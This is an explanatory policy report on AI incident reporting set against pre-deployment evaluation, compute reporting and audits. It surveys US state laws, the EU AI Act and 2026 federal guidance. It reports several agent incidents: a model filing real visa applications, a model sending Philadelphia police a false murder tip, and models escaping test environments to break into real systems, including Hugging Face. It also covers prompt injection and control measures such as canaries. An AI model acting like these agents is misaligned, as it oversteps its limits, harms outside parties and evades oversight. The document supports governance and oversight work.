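# AI incident reporting compared with pre-deployment evaluation, compute reporting and other oversight instruments

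## What overseers of AI need to know, and the ways they can learn it

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority, or a body shared by several companies, about events in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. It is one of several ways for outsiders to learn what an AI company's models do. A government can also arrange tests of models before release, require developers to declare the computing power they use, send in auditors, or protect employees who speak up. The European Union and several US states have written some of these into law. As of late 2026, no US federal law or regulation requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis of American and Chinese oversight in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

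A *model* is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Companies combine models with other software to make products. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser or control of a computer, and enough surrounding software to plan and act towards a goal over many steps. *Training* adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to keep a system from doing harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify these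 companies by a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

### What developers know, and what nobody knows

The developer of a model knows which data went into it, what safety problems came up during development and how it performed on internal tests, but much of this information stays inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, identifies this as one of the main obstacles to managing AI risk. It also acknowledges that companies have legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and the security of their models.

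A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed to the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the average scores as 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation, and 15% for what happens once people use the models. Regulators may have seen more than the public has. The last score may also reflect what developers don't know as much as what they choose not to disclose, since a company that offers its model for download has few ways to track how people use it.

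Developers also lack information about their own models, and not only about how they are used. Training optimises a model for something measurable, such as predicting the next word of a text, which only partly matches what the developer wants. Developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in a new model, and researchers often cannot trace why a particular input led to a particular output. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. Publishing those scores would not have alerted a regulator to the problem.

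Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, distinguish two kinds of ignorance about AI models. How a model will behave in some sensitive setting is a known unknown, because people can at least pose the question. A new capability that nobody thought to look for is an unknown unknown. Disclosure duties help with neither, because they move knowledge from a company to a government. Where the company lacks the knowledge, somebody has to produce it by testing the model or watching what it does in the world.

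In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and from three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian. OpenAI therefore took about two months to discover the access and about another month to report it to the government. A reporting deadline could have shortened the second delay but would not, on its own, have shortened the first.

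Governments have to make decisions in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because rules made on thin evidence may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, raises the most drastic possibility, that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Gailmard and colleagues cite the public warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about AI and biological weapons. Outsiders could not check the warnings because they rested on internal studies that the company had not published.

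### From training to later changes

After collecting data, a developer pre-trains the model. This first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders can count the chips and operations long before anyone can say what the finished model will do, and compute reporting relies on this. The developer, or the cloud company that rents out the chips, tells an authority about large training runs or computing clusters. *The Closing Window*, for example, proposes that developers report their stockpiles of hardware.

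Developers then refine the raw model, usually alternating between further training and tests until it meets their specifications. Pre-deployment evaluation happens at this stage. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release.

Companies also use models internally, including some more capable than any available to the public, and outsiders see very little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem for regulators. Whether a law covers a company depends on facts such as its training compute and its models' capabilities, but regulators cannot demand those facts until they have established that the law covers the company. The New York rules examined in the paper partly avoid this by requiring large frontier developers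 to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. Neither gives regulators a picture of normal internal operations that would help them recognise a worrying departure. Employees do see those operations, and whistleblower protection is the instrument meant to help them report concerns. In 2024, several current and former employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

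Incidents also happen before release. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The description of incident reporting by Gailmard and colleagues a year earlier, as an instrument for the period after deployment, is now too narrow. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises, that deals specifically with incidents during training and evaluation.

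A developer can release a model through a website or programming interface, where it can monitor use and cut off access, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A third-party audit can check whether the developer has kept its promises around release. For instance, one version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to stronger security and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction. An auditor would check whether those measures were in place when the model was released. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of such policies.

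After deployment, people use models on a scale that no test can imitate. By early 2026, at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems. Post-deployment monitoring detects patterns in this use. Anthropic's figures, for example, show that use of its own models is concentrated in software development and technical writing. Incident reporting identifies single events, such as a chatbot recommending violence to a user. Both depend on someone being able to observe what happens. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers of a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread, powered by publicly available models running on local machines. A developer cannot monitor a copy of its model that someone else has downloaded and runs on their own computer, so a reporting duty that falls only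 on developers would probably miss an attack like this.

Developers also keep updating models and connecting them to new data, and customers adapt them, sometimes weakening their safety features by accident. Such changes can take far too little computing to stand out in a system designed to spot enormous training runs. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by stronger ones. Earlier test results may no longer hold for the altered model, so somebody has to test it again, and an incident report from a user may be the first sign that this is necessary.

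### Four questions for every instrument

The questions to ask about each oversight instrument are when in a model's life it applies, what it covers, who has to notice something and report it, and what the information triggers.

What is in view can be an input, a capability, a behaviour or a harm. Take the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into the platform's systems during a security evaluation. The computing power that had gone into the models was an input. Their skill at breaking into computers was a capability, which a test can measure. Going after a real company from inside an evaluation was behaviour, and whatever damage Hugging Face suffered was harm. Information about inputs arrives early, while there is time to act, but it leaves nearly everything open about what will happen. A harm is concrete, and by then it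 is late. (Audits fit this scheme a little awkwardly, because an auditor mostly examines the company, its records and its procedures.)

Who has to notice and speak matters most for incident reporting, which Gailmard and colleagues call a passive form of monitoring: the authority opens a channel and waits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished in 2024 between mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs, and judged each of them too limited on its own. (Developers also brief officials informally about new capabilities or early test findings. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, classes that as information sharing and keeps the term incident reporting for formal notification.)

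The developer of an AI agent is often best placed to notice an incident, but is often also the party the incident would embarrass. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, while people outside the leading companies have only limited information about these systems. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, observes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the AI firms' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Two months later, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

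In an evaluation, testers look for problems themselves instead of waiting for a report, but they need some idea of what to look for. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a main benefit of incident reporting is that regulators can learn of a new kind of harm without having listed it beforehand.

The Hugging Face breach shows that the rules may require little follow-up to an incident. Californian officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but that EU rules required neither an independent external investigation nor any routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) says that reports can lead to fixes that keep a harm from recurring, the discovery of new risks, checks on whether safeguards work, and better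 estimates for insurers. Most of this work takes skilled staff. CAISSI, the main US government body for testing AI, has a yearly budget of about $15 million by Delo's figures, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

### Information and constraint

A licensing authority decides whether a company may release a model, a ban forbids certain models or uses, and liability makes a company pay for damage. An evaluation or an incident report gives somebody grounds to act, but does none of these things by itself.

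Some oversight instruments both produce information and constrain companies. Lawsuits can impose liability and also force disclosure, as when tobacco litigation exposed the companies' deception about what their own research had shown. But Bommasani and colleagues date the robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer to the 1950s and the big legal settlement to 1998, a delay few people would accept in learning about AI risks. Governments also combine the two functions in one package. Australia's, announced in November 2026 and still without a draft law, would require security controls as well as independent evaluation and rapid notification of incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the full list of requirements. The comparison here covers instruments that produce information, and includes licences, bans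 and liability only as actions that the information may prompt.

For the four main instruments, the short answers to the four questions are these:

| Instrument | When the look takes place | What is in view | Who must notice and speak | What it can set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | After an event, mostly in use; under some rules also in testing or internal use | Behaviour and harm | The developer; sometimes users, victims or outsiders | An investigation, a fix, a warning to other companies, new rules |
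| Pre-deployment evaluation | Before release | Capabilities, behaviour under test, strength of safeguards | The developer's own testers, a government institute or outside experts | Release, delay, or release with more safeguards |
| Compute reporting | Before or during training | Inputs: computing power and hardware | The developer or the cloud provider | Further legal duties, closer attention from the authority |
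| Third-party audit | At intervals, or around a release | The company's conduct, measured against the law or its own policy | An independent auditor with access to the company | A finding of compliance or breach, then correction or a penalty |

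## What counts as an AI incident, and who must report it

Any reporting duty must define the events it covers. Regulators, researchers and incident database maintainers define these events differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares their definitions and finds an important split over whether to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

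### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets common policy standards, published its definition in 2024. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm qualify:

- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
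- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines a *hazard* as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. A near miss is narrower, because it is an event that almost caused harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. If a nurse gives the dose and the patient falls ill, that is an incident. If the nurse spots the mistake in time, it is a near miss. If an engineer discovers, before anyone has relied on the system, that it misreads decimal points, the flaw is a hazard.

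Other definitions count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim likewise count events that harmed or could have harmed individuals, property or the environment.

People disagree about whether the law should require companies to report near misses. Hoefer gives the usual argument in favour, that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. Two CSET researchers proposed in 2025 that companies be required to report every incident, however minor, and every near miss. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that would have to write the reports, disagrees. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting,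 and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that serious cases would be lost among minor ones if definitions were broad, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently. The Forum would keep near-miss reporting voluntary.

The worry about the volume of reports is reasonable, especially if officials have to read each one by hand. But a near miss usually has no victim to complain, so under a voluntary system the authority usually learns of one only if the company chooses to report it. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

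Even a clear definition doesn't settle how to count incidents. If the faulty hospital system recommends the same wrong dose in 40 hospitals, that could count as one incident or 40. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. The choice affects any statistics drawn from the reports and whether many small harms from a single model add up to something the developer must report.

### Other things a company may report

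The Frontier Model Forum's paper distinguishes incident reporting from two activities that people often confuse with it. *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange in which companies, researchers and officials all contribute and learn. In March 2025 the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the time of its pilot) agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An incident report goes in one direction, usually from a company to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria. *Incident response* means containing the event and recovering from it. The Forum warns that a law can require reports without creating any capacity to respond.

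It also warns against deadlines so short that companies must explain an incident before they have investigated it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft reporting form deals with this by letting companies give the likely cause in the first report, along with what went wrong, and the definitive cause in the final report. The OECD and CSET forms ask for much more analysis at the start.

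*Flaw disclosure* means telling a developer or the public about a weakness, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. For example, a researcher might find a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards, and report it to the model's developer. If a criminal later uses the same jailbreak to write a virus that shuts down a hospital, there is an incident as well as a flaw.

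A developer can also discover that its model has a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence of such capabilities and the results of risk assessments, including safety tests before and after release, separately from incidents, which cover concrete harms and near misses. Developers would report all of this to governments, other developers and independent experts. A company can learn of a capability months before the model does any damage. An authority that receives only incident reports would not learn of it during that time unless another rule required the company to disclose its test results.

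### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents*. The law lists four:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk, roughly, as one of a frontier model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
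3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm. For instance, the first does not cover a theft of weights that injures nobody, even though the thief may keep the weights for years.

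New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage, but legislators replaced that definition with California's, as Sidhu and colleagues recount. According to National Law Review (2026), the Illinois act also follows California's list, and its reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

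The EU AI Act has two separate reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must report *serious incidents*, meaning those in which the system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. The Act's high-risk duties have not yet begun, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

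Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Under the code, developers should also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including those in which the model copies its own weights to another computer. The EU therefore covers some events that California would exclude because nobody was injured.

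| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
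| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much the same events | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risks | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
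| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for deaths, 15 for other cases | The national market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |

The three state laws require the company that trains the model to report incidents, and they use compute thresholds to determine which companies are covered. A bank or hospital that uses the model does not have to report under these laws, even if it is the first to notice a problem. In California, every frontier developer must report, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes fines only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

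California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although its emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it often prevents outsiders from telling whether a company reported on time or at all.

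### Control incidents

The US technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA took a different approach in voluntary guidance published on 16 October 2026. The guidance defines two kinds of event, neither of which has to involve harm. In a *control incident*, an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the measures that keep humans in charge. The limits may be implicit, so an operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the exact action. A *control near miss* stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

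In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, someone attacks a computer system or the information in it, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. The same event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. The agencies' other examples include an agent that makes a payment, contacts outsiders or moves machinery without authorisation.

The word "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by the operator or by an attacker. For example, an attacker might hide text on a web page telling any agent that reads it to send the attacker its user's files. If an agent obeys this *prompt injection*, the guidance treats its action as instructed. The guidance also treats an action as instructed if it was set off by a hidden trigger that someone built into the model. National Law Review (2026) describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

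Prompt injections are worth distinguishing from cases where an agent exceeds its limits on its own initiative, because the two call for different responses. A company that suffers a prompt injection needs to block the attacker and make its agents harder to trick, and existing cybersecurity practice covers much of this. If an agent finds a stray password and uses it without being told to, the model itself may be at fault, and other copies may do the same. Mixing the two in reports would also make it harder to learn how often agents exceed their limits unprompted.

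In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive at Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. It makes little difference to the owner of the stolen files who gave the order. The developer may not know at first whether anyone did, since somebody has to read the agent's records to find out. That is a good reason to report first and classify later, but it does not show that the categories should be merged. The executive also complains that the NIST document is written for developers and contains little for the outsiders whose systems their agents enter.

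The guidance does ask developers to notify those outsiders, even when an agent only passed through their systems to reach somewhere else. This is one of ten practices, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* groups into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Under the guidance, developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their confinement. They should keep agents away from the systems that monitor them, and place tripwires called "canaries" to catch agents that have escaped. After an incident, they should shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones, and preserve the weights and logs that investigators will need. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the event, for example by replaying what the agent did.

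If an incident happens during training, a careless repair could reinforce the behaviour that caused it, or teach the model to behave badly in ways that are harder to detect. The guidance therefore includes a precaution specific to AI, asking developers to design recovery that avoids both outcomes.

The agencies invite developers to send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's own AI security centre after making the reports that existing law requires. They ask which unsanctioned actions the agent took and why, and which systems it compromised. Compliance is voluntary, but National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give them some weight in court.

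### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

A week before the guidance appeared, the White House told developers that reporting was compulsory. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this on 9 October, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had created five days earlier under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, attributes the demand to the visa applications that an Anthropic model had filed by mistake on a State Department website.

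Under the demand, companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. The Force called this a critical national security duty and said it was not optional, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. The Force also expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The demand is broader than the agencies' guidance. Hoefer describes it as covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so it would still apply to events involving an attacker.

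Its legal force is doubtful. The statement included no penalty for late reporting, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that Axios, which broke the story, did not specify how compliance would be monitored. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump's announcement of the group did not indicate what authority it has. The accord that six technology companies had signed with Trump in September was voluntary, and he has ruled out federal AI regulation.

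Clayton's remarks also suggest that no reporting duty yet binds everyone. On 17 October he described the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements (MeriTalk, 2026). By then the Force had held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The Force has 120 days to make recommendations to the president, as Stan (2026) also reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends in February 2027.

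Companies may comply anyway, because the Force reports to the president and one of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies. But the demand has no written definition or deadline in days, so each company decides what to report and when.

### Hard examples

The visa applications are a useful test of these definitions because the model clearly crossed a limit but seems to have harmed nobody. The State Department said its systems were never compromised. On those facts, the event is not an incident under the OECD definition or a serious incident under the EU Act. It isn't a critical safety incident in California either, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests the model deceived Anthropic in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident, which seems right. The only US government texts that cover it are therefore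 a voluntary guideline and a demand of uncertain force.

Between July and October 2026, by the Mitiga executive's count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation. In about half, the actions reached an outside party. A definition based on harm would exclude the other half and probably many of the cases that did reach an outside party.

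In *red-teaming*, a kind of safety test, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If every success were a reportable incident, the most diligent testers would file the most reports, and companies would have a reason to test less. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, avoids this by covering only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

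The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered. In late November the bill was still in committee.

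Sponsors introduced Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an evaluation and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. Either fact might have put the breach outside the bill's scope.

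California's narrower exception applies to deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A model that unexpectedly deceived its developer during a maths test could still trigger a report if the deception demonstrated enough added risk. The federal guidance has no such exception and deals mainly with training and evaluation. A sensible boundary would be the edge of the test environment. Testers need freedom to provoke bad behaviour inside it, but that doesn't justify excusing a company from reporting an agent that gets out and enters someone else's computers.

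Models can also cause harm while working as intended. For example, an employer might ask a model to rank job applicants by their resemblance to its current staff, most of whom are men. The model does so accurately, and qualified women lose out. The OECD definition covers this because it includes the use of an AI system as well as its malfunction, and because discrimination violates people's rights. Article 73 would probably cover it too, once it applies. The state laws would not, and it would not be a control incident because the model followed its instructions.

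Even where reporting is required, the form may not suit such a case. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template focuses narrowly on the impact on users. In this example the user is the employer, while the people harmed are applicants who may not know that a model ranked them. The OECD's form covers a wider range of people and lets the reporter say whether the system was the direct cause or a contributing factor.

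NIST is planning separate guidance for these problems, possibly as a two-part update of its main incident-response manual, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A case like the hiring model's might fit neither part, since nobody attacked the model and it did not malfunction.

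### Past incidents held against the rules

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined whether real incidents show evidence of the monitoring and reporting that such rules call for. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 about how organisations govern AI after release. They excluded deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

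They compared these with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary risk management framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A program searched the news reports and other records attached to each incident for signs of compliance. For example, it counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system. It then rated each case as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

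The researchers found no evidence in 77.1% of the incidents of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires after a system goes on sale. They found no evidence of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied Article 73. Companies did more once the damage was public. They recalled, suspended or removed the system in some form in 57.5% of cases, mostly in reaction to outside pressure. The public record contained too little information to judge 92.2% of the 219 cases relevant to the GDPR.

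These figures do not measure how often companies break the law. The sample begins four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, and the duties in Articles 72 and 73 had not begun to apply when the study appeared. The NIST framework is voluntary. Reports to regulators are often confidential, so a search of news stories would miss many that companies had filed. The researchers acknowledge that they were not making legal judgements and that their program's ratings still need to be checked against experts' ratings. Their finding that 99.6% of incidents lacked a data protection impact assessment concerns a provision that is not among the nine in their coding scheme.

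Their central finding is that the organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. The researchers rated 87.5% of the 24 at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most valuable improvement a company can make.

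However, the gap is partly a result of the method. The program counted how an incident was discovered as one of its signs of compliance with Article 72, which favored incidents that companies detected themselves. The better-rated group is also small, at 24 cases, and companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways.

The 95% share of incidents that outsiders found has a similar weakness, as the researchers recognise, because a fault that a company quietly catches and fixes is unlikely to end up in a public database. By contrast, a 2025 study of internal records from generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that humans reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

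## How an incident becomes a report, and where reports are lost

For an authority to learn from an AI incident, somebody has to detect the event, attribute it to an AI system, recognise it as reportable and send a report with enough detail to be useful. The authority then has to investigate and pass on what it finds. An event can be lost at any of these steps, and the incidents that came to light in 2026 show most of the ways this happens.

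### Detection

Late on 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In a routine test, Anthropic had told the model to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, but according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, the page did not describe a suspect.

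When Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia crime website, the site's filter marked it as spam, so no detective read it. The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it more than eleven weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The filter prevented any harm, but it also removed the best chance that someone in Philadelphia would notice the false tip. Automatic defences probably hide many near misses this way, because people rarely look at what a defence has blocked.

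Developers are better placed because they can keep transcripts, which are full records of what a model read, wrote and did, but the volume of transcripts makes them hard to search. In July, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which models attack practice systems that should have no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The AI agents that Anthropic used for the search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, starting with a scan for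 signs of internet access.

The organisations that the models had entered were little better at noticing. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the first three had not noticed, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says that none had. On either account, an authority that relied on victims' complaints would have missed most of these break-ins.

The January transcripts had existed for about seven months before anyone found the break-in. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Detection therefore requires both good records and a reason for someone to search them.

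### Attribution and recognition

A victim that notices an intrusion may not know who or what caused it. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and suspected an AI agent, but OpenAI did not say until the following week that two of its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

Some cases stay unresolved for longer. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, found that agents had tried and failed to attack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. It also found unwanted agent activity involving the Justice and Commerce departments and the websites of five states. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* says that Transluce could not firmly tie all of this activity to OpenAI. A website's log typically shows an IP address, a time and a request, and the address may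 belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. Without the developer's help, an outsider often cannot trace the activity any further.

Recognising that an event matters can be just as hard. Anthropic had told Haiku never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A search for broken instructions could therefore have missed Haiku's false tip. Somebody had to judge that inventing a witness statement was wrong even though no instruction mentioned it.

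People who make that judgement can disagree. Anthropic said that the tip and the other cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay in telling them "unacceptable" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, 2026). Anthropic had searched first for incidents as severe as the break-ins, then for milder ones. That order is sensible for a company with limited staff, but the people affected by milder incidents wait longest. An employee might also correctly conclude that the law doesn't require a report, since the tip injured nobody.

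### Reporting and what follows

A company can know about an incident and not disclose it. Nolan (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier that year. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

One plausible reason companies don't report incidents is that they fear the consequences. After the Hugging Face breach became public, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over it. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit, but companies will still consider it when deciding whether to disclose their next incident.

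Companies may also delay notices until their public report is nearly ready. Anthropic knew about the tip on 28 September but did not tell the Philadelphia police until 7 October. It contacted the State Department about the mistaken visa applications on 8 October and published its report on 9 October. The dates suggest that Anthropic held back at least some notices while it prepared the report. The delay may have made the notices more accurate, but the police notice concerned a single fact, which Anthropic could have passed on at once.

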